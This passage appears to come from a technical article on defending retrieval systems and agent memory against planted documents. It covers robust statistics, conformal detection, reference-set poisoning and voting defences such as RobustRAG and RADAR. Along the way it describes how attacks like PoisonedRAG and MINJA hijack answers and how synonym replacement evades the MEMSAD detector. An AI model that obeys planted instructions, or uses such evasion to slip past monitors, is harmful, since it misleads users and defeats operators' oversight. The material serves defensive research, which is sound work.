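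5. Go back to step 1 with the remaining points.

In the version for normal data, fewer than a third of the points removed in each round are honest. The set therefore gets cleaner every time, even though the filter discards some honest data.

### How many documents the filter needs

The guarantees depend on what the honest data look like. The table leaves out constant factors, so its last column gives only a rough size.

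| Honest data | Error in the mean | Documents needed | For 768 dimensions and ε = 0.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tails no heavier than normal, known covariance | $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ | $p/\varepsilon^2$ | 76,800 |
| Standard deviation at most σ in every direction | $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ | $p/\varepsilon$, plus logarithmic factors | 7,680 |

For normally distributed data, no method can get the error below order ε, however many documents it has. An exhaustive search over directions reaches order ε, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

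A batch of ten is hundreds or thousands of times smaller than these sizes, and even the 1,000 documents on one topic are too few. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) tested estimators with too few points, using 500 points in 500 dimensions with 10% of the points hostile. The ordinary mean, which filters nothing, had an error of 2.47, while the standard spectral filter had a far larger error of 13.49.

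The filter failed because it never found a reason to stop. It treated any variance above 1.69 as a sign of attack. With as many dimensions as points, purely honest data have a variance of about 4 in their most variable direction, just by chance. The filter therefore kept deleting until only a few points remained. Anderson and Phillips replaced the fixed limit with

$$\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{p}{n}} + \frac{t}{\sqrt{n}}\right)^2$$

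where $t$ is a safety margin, and the error fell to 1.07. Their proof for this limit requires at least 16 points and at most 16 dimensions per point. Ten embeddings have 77 dimensions per document.

The corrected filter still depended on knowing the covariance. Anderson and Phillips took language-model embeddings of the word "field" in sentences about farmland and mixed in embeddings of the same word in sentences about fields of study. They used 400 embeddings at a time, each with 384 to 768 dimensions. The corrected spectral filter failed badly on this data. A related method, which scores points over many directions instead of one, came close to the mean of the clean data, but only with an extra rule that stopped it after it had removed twice the expected share of hostile points. Real embeddings don't follow the distributions assumed in the proofs, so operators would need to test any such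 method on their own collection.

A whole corpus can be large enough for this kind of scoring, and computing time is not the main obstacle. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) presents a filter whose running time grows almost in proportion to the amount of data. In a corpus of a million documents, a scan could detect a campaign that planted 10,000 documents in one region of the embedding space. If those documents were at a typical distance from the mean, they would add about 7.7 to the variance in the direction of that region, which would otherwise be 1.

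The same scan would miss a flood aimed at a single question. Five planted documents in a million add only about 0.004 to the variance in their direction, while chance alone can raise the highest variance in clean data to about 1.06. The corpus has enough documents for the method, but the attacker's share of them is too small to detect. Scanning only the batch would make that share large but leave too few documents for the method to work.

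### An accurate mean is not a label for each document

The guarantees concern the estimated mean, but a retrieval system needs to know which documents to remove. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that individual outliers can be impossible to identify in high dimensions, even when together they move the mean a lot. The filter only has to find the outliers that noticeably shift the mean. If hostile points lie in random directions at a typical distance, their effects largely cancel out, and the filter can keep them all and still estimate the mean accurately.

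Protecting the corpus mean is the wrong goal when defending against an injected instruction. One payload document has almost no effect on the mean, so the filter can leave it in, but the document can still take over the answer to the one question that retrieves it.

The method is better suited to false claims repeated across several documents. When Jiao and colleagues grouped retrieved documents by similarity, all the planted ones fell into a single group in 862 of 900 cases, although varied decoys would prevent this.

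### Tests on retrieved embeddings

Some defences apply many-dimensional scores to small batches anyway. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, use a separate language model, the encoder, to measure how each document changes the model's internal state when it is about to answer the question. For a batch of ten, the method works as follows:

1. The encoder processes the question alone and then the question with each document. The difference between the two internal states is the document's shift.
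2. The program keeps only the dimensions that respond strongly to at least one document, and shortens unusually long shifts. Both limits are a median plus a MAD.
3. It subtracts the average shift, which mostly reflects the topic that all ten documents share.
4. It computes the geometric median of what is left. A document's score combines how far its direction differs from the geometric median and how far it differs from its four nearest neighbours.
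5. It discards documents beyond a limit that it sets for each batch, and passes at most the five best-scoring ones to the generator.

When one document in ten was planted, attacks succeeded on 3% to 11% of questions, compared with 24% to 65% without a defence. These ranges cover three attacks, three question collections and three models. Discarding half the batch lowered accuracy in some settings. On clean MS MARCO batches, accuracy stayed at 82% with Mistral 7B but fell from 86% to 72% with Llama 3.1 8B.

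Quan and colleagues also prove that the method removes every planted document if honest documents are a majority and are well separated from the planted ones. The theorem requires the average honest shift to be more than 1.25 times as long as the greatest distance between any two honest shifts. Step 3 makes the ten remaining shifts add up to zero, so with one planted document the average honest shift is a ninth as long as the planted one. The planted shift must therefore be over eleven times as long as that greatest distance, and few batches of real web pages are likely to be so uniform. In a batch with no planted documents, the average honest shift is zero, so the theorem doesn't apply.

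The experiments are better evidence than the theorem, and they show a limit below half of the retrieved documents. With two planted documents out of ten, the attack success rate stayed under 14%. With four or more, the generator gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one.

Attackers who knew the method and targeted one component at a time did only slightly better. On HotpotQA, for example, the success rate rose from 8% to 11%. But these attackers could not query the encoder, BGE-M3. Anyone can download it, so an attacker who knows the rule could score candidate documents with the same model before planting them. Quan and colleagues did not test that case.

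A 2026 master's thesis at South Dakota State University evaluated two detectors that use the embeddings directly. One computes a local Mahalanobis distance, which compares a document's embedding with neighbouring retrieved embeddings. The other, spectral analysis, looks for anomalies in a graph of the similarities between retrieved documents, and is different from the spectral filter described above. The thesis tested both detectors against two existing attacks, PoisonedRAG and PoisonCraft, on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA.

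| Attack | Better detector | AUC on Natural Questions | AUC on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| PoisonedRAG | Spectral analysis | 0.80 | – |
| PoisonCraft | Local Mahalanobis distance | 0.88 | 0.80 |

If an AUC of 0.80 holds within a batch of nine honest documents and one planted one, about two of the honest documents will look more suspicious than the planted one on average. At an AUC of 0.88, about one will. A detector that deleted the top-scoring document would therefore often delete an honest one. Both detectors still caused fewer false alarms than the defence in *EcoSafeRAG* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues), which looks for malicious content by analysing how varied the context around sentences is.

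The thesis concludes that each attack leaves different traces and that no single detector is best for every attack, so it recommends combining several. Combining detectors is sensible against existing attacks, but their false alarms add up, as they do with separate features. Neither attack was designed to evade these detectors.

Embeddings also have a weakness as features. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) points out that planted documents must lie close to the question in embedding space for the retriever to return them. Relevant honest documents lie there too, so a detector that uses only distance can confuse the two.

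*MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) screens new entries in an AI agent's memory and rejects those whose embeddings are unusually similar to past queries. Gowda proves that, for the simplest version of the detection score, any small continuous change to the embedding that lowers the score also lowers the entry's retrieval rank. A single feature that the attacker needs can therefore be more useful to a detector than many that the attacker can change without weakening the attack. However, the proof doesn't cover changes of wording, and in Gowda's tests replacing words with synonyms evaded detection with almost no loss in retrieval.

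### When most documents are hostile

Adding features doesn't lift the one-half limit, because an attacker with a majority can imitate the honest group on every feature. Suppose a collection has 1,000 documents about the museum's opening hours, of which 250 are honest and say the museum closes on Monday. The attacker writes the other 750 in three groups of 250, each as varied as the honest group, giving the closing day as Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday respectively. An algorithm may find all four groups, but nothing in the documents shows which one is honest.

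List-decodable learning returns a list of candidate means instead of a single estimate. If a share $\alpha$ of the data is honest, the list has about $1/\alpha$ candidates, and with high probability at least one of them is close to the true mean. For the museum collection, the list would have about four candidates.

Diakonikolas and Kane describe a version of the spectral filter that produces such a list. When the documents vary too much in some direction but nearly all of them lie close together, the algorithm removes the few that are far away. Otherwise, it can't determine which side is hostile, so it splits the set into two overlapping subsets, at least one of which keeps almost all the honest documents, and continues with both. A limit on the combined size of the subsets keeps their number manageable.

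The best candidate becomes less accurate as the honest share α shrinks. If honest data have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, the smallest possible error is of order $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$. That is about 2σ when a quarter of the documents are honest and about 10σ when 1% are. These methods also need far more documents than a batch contains.

The defense must then use something other than the documents' positions to pick the right candidate. RAGDefender uses the similarity between passages, which an attacker can control. A few documents that the operator already trusts would be safer to use, since the attacker can't change them.

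## Comparing with a trusted reference set instead of the batch

A reference set contains documents that the operator believes are clean and keeps separate from the retriever's results. The operator computes the median, the MAD or the threshold from these documents and applies the result to every batch. An attacker who floods a batch then can't change the standard used to judge it.

Suppose the reference set is the nine honest documents from the earlier batch of ten, which are 400 to 610 characters long. Their median is 510 and their MAD is 30, so with a threshold of 2.5 the rule flags any document longer than 621 characters. When documents were compared within the batch, the limit rose from 663 characters with one attacker document to 1,178 with four, and disappeared with five. With the reference set, the limit stays at 621 even if all ten retrieved documents are hostile.

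### The conformal p-value

A threshold of 2.5 has a known false-alarm rate only if honest values are normally distributed, and lengths and command-word densities usually aren't. Conformal prediction avoids this assumption by using ranks. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, describe the standard version for outliers. Take $n$ reference documents $x_1, \dots, x_n$, a new document $x$, and any function $s$ that gives more suspicious documents higher scores. The conformal p-value is

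$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(x_i) \ge s(x)\}}{n + 1}$$

and the rule flags the document if $p$ is at most $\alpha$, the false-alarm rate that the operator has chosen.

The proof assumes that an honest new document is exchangeable with the $n$ reference documents, which means that every ordering of the $n+1$ documents is equally likely. If no two scores are equal, the new document is equally likely to have any of the $n+1$ ranks. If it has the $r$-th highest score, $r-1$ reference documents score higher, so its p-value is $r/(n+1)$. At most $\alpha(n+1)$ ranks give a p-value of $\alpha$ or less, and each rank has probability $1/(n+1)$, so the probability of a false alarm is at most $\alpha$. Ties can only raise the p-value, so the bound still holds when some scores are equal.

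The argument works for skewed lengths and for features that are usually zero. A page without command words gets a p-value of 1, and the operator never has to divide by a MAD of zero. The score can also combine many features, as long as the operator fits it on documents other than the $n$ used for the p-value. Hundreds of clean documents may be enough to estimate a covariance matrix, which is not possible with a batch of ten.

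The smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a strict rule needs a large reference set.

| Chosen false-alarm rate | Fewest reference documents | False alarms per 100,000 honest documents, at most |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 9 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 99 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 10 |

These rates are averages over all the reference sets the operator might have drawn. With 99 documents and a rate of 1%, the rule flags anything that scores above the highest-scoring reference document, so one document sets the threshold. There is a 14% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 2%. With 999 documents, the tenth-highest score sets the threshold, and that chance falls to about 0.5%.

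The bound covers only false alarms. If attack documents have the same score distribution as honest ones, the rule catches at most 1% of them.

### Ten clean sets of documents per question

An operator can also use the generator's behaviour on clean text as the reference. Levi (2026), in *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems*, tested this with 100 HotpotQA questions and planted texts from PoisonedRAG. The test had four steps for each question:

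1. Levi assembled up to ten sets of five clean documents and had Llama 3.1 8B summarise each set.
2. For each summary, the software recorded the activations in the model's last layer, an embedding of the text, and TokenSAR, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the words it produced.
3. It computed the mean and standard deviation of the TokenSAR values. For the activations and embeddings, it did the same with each vector's distance from the centre of the reference vectors.
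4. Levi replaced the clean documents with planted ones, one after another, until more than half the set was hostile. Each time, the software applied Grubbs' test, a standard test for outliers based on the mean and standard deviation, at a 10% level.

The method missed 486 of the 2,496 contaminated sets, or 19.5%. TokenSAR caught 2,010, embeddings 1,972 and activations 1,950. TokenSAR alone accounts for every detection, so the other two measures added nothing to the total, although Levi describes the three as partly complementary. Levi gives only one total for all levels of contamination, so it is unclear whether a single planted document is harder to detect than three.

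Summaries worked as well as answers to the actual question, so the defender may not need to know which question the attacker has targeted. However, both versions missed exactly 486 sets, which would be a surprising coincidence for separately generated texts and needs checking.

Levi leaves measuring false alarms to later work with more clean sets, but they could be frequent. With ten normally distributed reference values, the cut-off in Grubbs' test is 2.18 standard deviations, and a clean eleventh value lies beyond it about 7% of the time. The rate may be much higher for activations and embeddings, because the ten reference vectors determine the centre and so lie closer to it than a new vector does. If the vectors are independent and have many dimensions, a new clean vector is on average about 11% farther from the centre than the reference vectors are. When the reference distances have a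 standard deviation of only 5% of their mean, that difference alone puts a typical clean summary about two standard deviations above the mean reference distance.

The method also requires several clean sets of documents for each question. An operator who has them could often answer from those documents directly, so the approach best suits a short list of sensitive questions known in advance.

### Clean memory entries as the reference

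MEMSAD, the detector that Gowda built for the memory of AI agents, needs far less preparation. It keeps a history $H$ of recent queries and scores a new entry $c$ by its similarity to the closest one:

$$s(c) = \max_{q \in H} \cos\big(E(c), E(q)\big)$$

where $E$ is the embedding. In the main tests, the program scored 50 clean entries in this way and rejected a new entry if its score was more than two standard deviations above their mean.

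Gowda's theorem linking detection to retrieval rank follows almost directly from this formula, because for the closest stored query the detection score and the retrieval score are the same function of the entry's embedding. The theorem covers only questions that resemble a stored query, so an entry written for a question nobody has asked yet can rank highly for that question without a high detection score. Gowda tested a version that averages the highest similarity with the mean similarity to all stored queries, and only a weaker form of the theorem holds for it.

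Detection was uneven across three attacks, each tested with between five and fifteen planted entries:

- **AgentPoison**, whose entries respond to a trigger phrase in the query, escaped completely when the history held ordinary queries. MEMSAD caught every entry when the history held queries with the trigger, but a defender will rarely know the phrase beforehand.
- **MINJA**, whose attacker only sends queries and lets the agent store the result, had 40% of its entries caught.
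- **InjecMEM**, which needs a single interaction, had 20% caught.

An attacker who knew the threshold could evade detection for 80% to 100% of entries by replacing only about four or five words per entry with synonyms. In another of Gowda's tables, MEMSAD still catches 80% of MINJA entries after synonym replacement, so the size of this weakness is uncertain. Adding a check on character patterns raised detection of InjecMEM to 60%, or 40% after synonym replacement.

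The threshold depends heavily on whether the calibration queries match the system's real use. MEMSAD flagged no clean entries in the main test, but in a separate test it flagged 9% to 14% of them when the calibration queries matched real use, 37% when half of them matched, and over 95% when they were random or off-topic. Its AUC for MINJA was 0.91 in all four cases, so it ranked the entries equally well each time and only the threshold was wrong. A conformal threshold would have the same problem, because off-topic calibration queries violate its exchangeability assumption.

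### Testing the batch as a whole

A two-sample test compares a group of documents with the reference set and estimates whether both could come from the same distribution. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies this idea to user prompts to a language model. The proposed test compares the model's hidden states on incoming prompts with those on an attack-free reference. It detected jailbreaks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. The main difficulty is that most incoming prompts are benign, which dilutes the signal from attacks.

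A simple test on the average score shows how dilution works for retrieved documents. Let honest scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let hostile scores average $\delta$ with the same spread. If $m$ of $n$ documents are hostile, they shift the standardised average by

$$\frac{m\,\delta}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test flags the batch when the standardised average exceeds 2.33. The table compares its detection rates for ten documents and $\delta = 2$ with those of ten separate tests that together have the same false-alarm rate.

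| Hostile documents in ten | Test on the average | Ten separate tests |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% | 15% |
| 2 | 14% | 26% |
| 3 | 33% | 36% |
| 4 | 58% | 45% |
| 5 | 80% | 53% |

Testing each document separately is better for finding a lone payload document, and testing the batch's average score is better against a flood. Additional hostile documents make the batch easier to detect with the average test, whereas they hide each other when each document is scored relative to the rest of the batch. Decoys with ordinary values would weaken this effect by lowering the average score of the hostile documents. The operator also can't tell from a flagged batch which documents to remove.

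Pooling the results of many queries can make detection worse. Five hostile documents among 1,000 shift the average by only 0.32, and the test detects them 2% of the time, barely above its false-alarm rate. If the attacker's share stays constant, detection improves slowly as the pool grows. To have a 50% chance of detecting the attack, the test needs about 135 documents when 10% are hostile and 13,500 when 1% are.

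Grouping related traffic first can reduce dilution. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for attacks spread over many conversations with an AI agent. With ten times as many benign conversations as hostile ones, it found 81% to 87% of these attacks, compared with 75% for a standard monitor. Both flagged 2% to 3% of benign conversations.

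### Hostile documents in the reference set

Operators may build a reference set by sampling their existing corpus, which can already contain planted documents. In experiments on nine datasets, Bashari and colleagues found that ordinary contamination makes conformal tests too cautious. Outliers in the reference set usually have high scores, which raise the threshold, so the test produces fewer false alarms than intended but also detects fewer attacks.

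Their bound on the false-alarm rate, for $n_0$ honest and $n_1$ hostile reference documents, is

$$P(p \le \alpha) \le \alpha - \frac{n_1}{n_0 + 1}\,(1 - \alpha - F_1)$$

where $F_1$ is the expected share of the hostile reference documents that score no higher than the threshold. An attacker who wants the rule to flag honest pages would plant documents with low scores, which makes $F_1$ equal to 1. The bound is then $\alpha\,(1 + n_1/(n_0+1))$. With 950 honest and 50 hostile documents, a false-alarm rate of 1% rises to at most 1.05%, so this attack achieves almost nothing.

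Planting high-scoring documents is far more effective. Suppose the reference set has 999 documents, ten of them hostile with extremely high scores, and the chosen rate $\alpha$ is 1%. Any new document with a lower score than those ten has a p-value of at least 11/1,000, so the rule never flags it. With 99 reference documents, one hostile document is enough. The attacker needs to control a share of about $\alpha$ of the reference set, whereas a median and MAD computed from the same set stay bounded until nearly half of it is hostile. The conformal rule gives an exact limit on false alarms but needs a much cleaner reference set than the median and MAD do.

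Deleting the highest-scoring reference documents can raise the false-alarm rate, because some of them may be honest. If all 999 documents are clean and the operator deletes the top ten, the threshold falls to the original 19th-highest score, and the false-alarm rate almost doubles to 1.9%. Bashari and colleagues instead have a person inspect the highest-scoring documents, perhaps 50 of them, and delete only confirmed outliers. In their experiments, this recovered much of the lost detection, especially at low false-alarm rates. Most operators can manage to read 50 documents, although a reader can easily miss a well-written false claim.

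### Drift and slow poisoning

Even a clean reference set goes out of date. If a support site adds a product with long manuals, those legitimate pages will exceed a length limit based on last year's articles. The operator then has to update the reference set, and each update gives an attacker a chance to influence it.

Gowda analyses how much history an updated baseline should use. If scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and their mean drifts by $\Delta$ per step, an average over the last $m$ steps has a sampling error of about $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$ and a drift error of about $m\Delta$. The two are equal when

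$$m = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^{2/3}$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 0.0001$, the best window is about 100 entries. A shorter window follows honest changes faster, but an attacker needs fewer documents to fill it.

Leaving flagged documents out of each update repeats the trimming mistake. If the operator uses a 1% rule and builds each new reference set only from documents that weren't flagged, the true false-alarm rate rises to about 2% after one full update and 3% after two. A person should review the flagged documents and put the honest ones back.

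In *ANTIDOTE*, a classic network security study of slow poisoning, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) attacked a detector that monitors traffic in a backbone network. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which normal traffic varies most, and flags traffic that these directions don't explain. The operator retrains it every week on the previous week's data, excluding anything it flagged.

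An attacker who plans to overwhelm a target can first add harmless extra traffic along the same route. This raises the variance in that direction, so PCA treats the direction as normal. Before poisoning, the PCA detector missed 3.67% of attacks. After a week of extra traffic that raised the average load on the affected links by 10%, it missed 28%. In the gradual version, called Boiling Frog, the load rose by only 5% a week. The detector rejected only about 5% of the extra traffic each week, and after three weeks it missed 50% of attacks. Using more principal components did not help, as Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) had noted in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*.

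ANTIDOTE, the proposed replacement for PCA, searches for the directions with the largest median absolute deviation (MAD) instead of the largest variance. It sets its threshold from the median and MAD of the traffic those directions don't explain. The paper reports that poisoning had little effect on ANTIDOTE and that it performed about as well as PCA when there was no attack.

A calculation for document scores suggests why the MAD helps. It assumes that honest scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each update replaces the whole reference set, and the attacker supplies 20% of the new documents, all scoring exactly at the current limit so that the rule accepts them. The threshold is 2.5 in both columns.

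| Updates | Limit from mean and standard deviation | Limit from median and MAD |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 10.4 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 27.3 | 3.8 |

If the limit is set from the mean and standard deviation, each update lets the attacker plant more extreme documents, which raise the limit again. The median and the MAD depend on how many documents lie far out but not on how far out they are, so the attacker gains nothing more after the first update. This protection requires most of the documents in every update to come from honest sources, but on an obscure topic the attacker may write most of the new ones. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives bounds for a related detector, which measures distance from a continually updated centre, when the attacker controls all or part of the incoming data.

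The calculation also leaves out honest drift, which is hard to tell apart from slow poisoning. Rubinstein and colleagues had to use synthetic traffic for their multi-week tests because six months of real traffic changed too much for PCA to work consistently from week to week. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) reports that a monitor caught a slowly growing campaign far less often than an abrupt one, and that freezing the reference set made up only part of the difference.

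An operator can keep two reference sets, one frozen and one updated regularly, and compare the limits they produce. When the limits diverge, a person can read the newest reference documents before the updated limit takes effect.

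## Limiting what retrieved documents can do to the answer

A clean reference set stops an attacker from moving the threshold, but a payload document with ordinary feature values still passes. A defender can let such a document in and limit how far it changes the answer. RobustRAG, the most effective of the five defences tested in *DenialRAG*, works this way.

### Answering from each document separately

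Normally the generator reads all ten documents in one prompt, so a hostile document can change how it interprets the other nine. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a system in which the generator answers the question ten times, using a single document each time, and software combines the answers. A hostile document can therefore corrupt only the answer based on it.

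For multiple-choice questions, the software takes a majority vote. Suppose $a$ honest documents lead to the right answer, $b$ lead to the most common wrong one, and the rest lead to "I don't know". At worst, each attacker document displaces a right vote and adds a vote for the leading wrong answer. After $m$ such replacements, the right answer still wins if

$$a - m > b + m, \qquad \text{or} \qquad m < \frac{a-b}{2}$$

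The last column below shows the attacker's worst luck, when the planted documents displace right votes only after everything else has gone.

| Right votes in ten | Wrong votes | "I don't know" | Attacker documents the answer always survives | With luck |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The row with three correct votes is the most realistic. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 19% to 31% of the texts retrieved from Google contained the correct answer word for word, depending on the question collection. So the attacker mostly competes with two or three documents, regardless of the batch size.

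An operator can also put several documents in each call, which gives the model more context but leaves fewer votes. Ten documents in groups of two produce five votes, so three attacker documents in different groups are enough for a majority.

Free text is harder to count, because "Monday" and "it closes on Mondays" are the same answer. Xiang and colleagues offer two methods:

- **Keywords.** The software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each one once per answer. The model then writes the final answer from the frequent keywords alone, without seeing the documents.
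- **Decoding.** At each step, the software adds up the probabilities that the separate calls give to every possible next token. One document can add at most 1 to any token's total, so $m$ hostile documents can't overturn a lead of more than $m$ among the honest ones.

The keyword method includes a keyword in the final prompt only if it appears in at least three informative answers or 20% of them, whichever is lower. That takes two documents when there are ten informative answers but only one when there are five or fewer, so a single attacker document can get its keyword into the prompt when few honest documents answer the question. For the attack to succeed, the model must still choose that keyword over the honest one.

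Xiang and colleagues certify a question if no set of $m$ malicious passages can make the final answer wrong. Checking this requires the benign passages and the correct answer, so a developer can certify a share of the questions in a test collection, but an operator can't certify the answer to a live query.

Mistral 7B answered 81% of multiple-choice news questions correctly without an attack, and 71% of the questions had a certificate against one hostile passage in ten. On news questions with short written answers, the keyword method was right 71% of the time without an attack, but only 38% of questions had that certificate. Two real attacks left its accuracy at 72%. Its accuracy under the best possible attack is unknown but lies between 38% and 72%. When half of the ten passages were hostile, no question had a certificate.

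On one processor, the separate calls took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as a single call. The method also suits only questions that one document can answer. If one page gives the museum's closing day and another says that the rule changes in winter, no single call includes both.

### The largest consistent set

Reducing ten documents to a few keywords loses a lot when the answer is a paragraph. ReliabilityRAG uses the separate answers only to choose documents, and then gives the model their full text:

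1. The model answers the question from each document separately. The software drops documents that lead to "I don't know".
2. A natural language inference model compares every pair of answers. If it puts the probability of a contradiction at 50% or more, the software draws a line between the two documents.
3. The software finds the largest set of documents with no lines between them. If several sets are equally large, it takes the one with the higher-ranked documents.
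4. The model answers the question again from that set.

Suppose documents 1, 2 and 4 say that the museum closes on Monday, and documents 3 and 5 say Tuesday. The largest consistent set is 1, 2 and 4. Without document 4, the two sets would be tied at two documents each, and documents 1 and 2 would win because they rank higher.

The software has to check every subset of the documents, about a million for 20 documents and far too many for 50. For larger batches, it draws 20 samples of two documents each, has the model answer from each sample, and looks for the largest consistent set among the 20 answers. Higher-ranked documents are more likely to be sampled. In the tests, each document had 0.9 times the weight of the one ranked just above it.

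ReliabilityRAG works better on long answers than RobustRAG's keyword method. When Llama 3.2 3B wrote biographies with no attack, it scored 73 out of 100 with ReliabilityRAG and 56 with RobustRAG.

### What the certificate assumes

The largest consistent set is exactly the set of honest documents if the contradiction check makes no mistakes, fewer than half of the documents are hostile, and the honest documents agree with each other and contradict the hostile ones.

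Shen and colleagues prove a second result for an imperfect check. If at most a fifth of the documents are hostile, the probability that the chosen set contains none of them approaches 1 exponentially fast as the batch grows. With $h$ honest documents and a constant $\mu$ below one half, the check may report a false contradiction between two honest answers with a probability below

$$\frac{\mu}{h}$$

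and may miss a contradiction between an honest and a hostile answer with a probability below roughly

$$\frac{(1-\mu)h - 1}{e\,h}$$

With eight honest documents and $\mu = 1/4$, these limits are 3.1% and 23%. With sixteen, the first limit falls to 1.6%, so a larger batch strengthens the guarantee but needs a more accurate check. The model that Shen and colleagues use labels 91% of ordinary test pairs correctly and 70% of deliberately hard ones. Those figures combine all kinds of error, but they suggest that the limits are hard to meet. In simulations with error rates of 5% and 20% to 40%, hostile documents rarely entered the set until they made up about three in ten documents, so the proof's limits may be stricter than necessary.

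The proof also assumes that mistakes on different pairs are independent, which is harder to accept. Honest documents that agree produce nearly the same answer, so a hostile answer that passes the comparison with one of them will probably pass with the rest.

The sampling version's certificate depends on the hostile documents' share of the weight. More than half of the samples must be clean on average, and with two documents per sample this holds if the hostile share is below 29%. At the weights used in the tests, an attacker exceeds that limit by holding the top four of 50 places, but not by holding the bottom 38.

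The ranking therefore has to be hard to manipulate. Shen and colleagues point out that search engines have spent two decades fighting manipulation, which is a fair argument for trusting rankings on the open web. The argument is much weaker for a private collection whose retriever ranks by embedding similarity, because PoisonedRAG's planted texts took most of the top five places in that setting.

### The adaptive test, by position

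Shen and colleagues tested one attack that exploits the correlated mistakes. The hostile document made the model name both the right answer and a wrong alternative, and the contradiction check rarely counts such a response as contradicting the right answer. They used Mistral 7B, 50 documents and the sampling version.

| Place of the hostile document | Selected, ordinary attack | Selected, adaptive attack | Accuracy, ordinary attack | Accuracy, adaptive attack |
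|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 61.4% | 72.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| 25 | 12.3% | 12.6% | 69.0% | 70.6% |
| 50 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 71.8% | 71.2% |

When placed first, the adaptive document entered the final set more often than the ordinary one but did no more damage, because the model usually gave the right answer when honest documents were also present. With no defence and the hostile document in last place, the adaptive attack was weaker than the ordinary one, leaving accuracy at 33% rather than 9%. The test therefore doesn't show how well the defence would work against an attack that gets past the check without becoming weaker.

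The system is protected from documents further down the list mainly because sampling makes it less likely to read them. Before the system removes uninformative documents, the document in place 50 has about a 2% chance of entering at least one of the 20 samples, compared with 28% for place 25 and 99% for place 1.

Another of their experiments raises doubts about how much the contradiction check contributes. When they reversed its verdicts at random half the time, the verdicts carried no information. Yet with a hostile document in the last of ten places, accuracy was still 51%, compared with 60% for the working defence and 12% for no defence. Most of the gain in that setting must come from something else, perhaps from discarding documents at all. The check mattered more when the hostile document was in first place, where accuracy was 55% with random verdicts, 68% with the working defence and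 49% with no defence.

### The min-cut defence

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, presented a related defence at ICML that doesn't need to search through subsets. It also starts from a separate answer for each document. For document $i$, let $y_i$ be 1 if the software keeps it and 0 if not. RADAR looks for the choice with the lowest total cost, or energy:

$$E(y) = \sum_i \big(y_i F_i + (1-y_i) S_i\big) + \sum_{i<j} M_{ij}\,|y_i - y_j|$$

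Keeping a document adds a penalty $F_i$, its average contradiction with the others, weighted toward documents central to the consensus. Discarding it adds $S_i$, which is high for a document that is central and ranks well. Keeping one document of a pair and discarding the other adds $M_{ij}$, the degree to which their answers imply each other. Because no $M_{ij}$ is negative, a standard network-flow method, the minimum cut, quickly finds the exact lowest total penalty.

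RADAR guarantees that it finds the lowest energy exactly, but no theorem links the lowest energy to the honest documents or establishes how many attacker documents the system can withstand. If six documents in a batch of ten agree perfectly on one answer and four on another, the six get a centrality of 1 and the four get 0, whichever group is honest.

Chen and colleagues compared all three defences on RealtimeQA, a set of news questions, with DeepSeek as the generator. The table gives the success rate of injections that dictate a wrong answer.

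| Hostile documents | No defence | RobustRAG | ReliabilityRAG | RADAR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Top 1 of 10 | 74% | 7% | 15% | 11% |
| Top 2 of 10 | 82% | 28% | 32% | 30% |
| Top 1 of 50 | 65% | 9% | 18% | 5% |
| Top 3 of 50 | 86% | 25% | 50% | 30% |
| Last 3 of 50 | 21% | 4% | 3% | 8% |

RobustRAG let through the fewest attacks in most rows, while RADAR gave the most correct answers when the hostile documents were at the top. The attack that names two answers raised RADAR's failure rate by at most three percentage points. RADAR took 21 seconds per question with ten documents and 87 seconds with 50, compared with two seconds with no defence. It spent most of that time generating the separate answers.

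RADAR can also carry its previous answer forward as an extra document, so a sudden influx of hostile documents has to outweigh that answer. On questions whose answers change from year to year, this raised accuracy from 48% to 64% when the top document contained an injection. But it can also preserve an outdated answer. In one failure that Chen and colleagues describe, the only informative honest document was new, the hostile document dominated the consensus, and the system discarded the correct document and kept the old answer.

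### A majority of the documents that answer

Three hostile documents at the top of a list of 50 defeated each defence at least a quarter of the time, although they made up only 6% of the list. This is probably because many of the other 47 are irrelevant to the question. If only three honest documents and two hostile ones answer it, the attacker has 40% of the votes, whether the batch has ten documents or 50.

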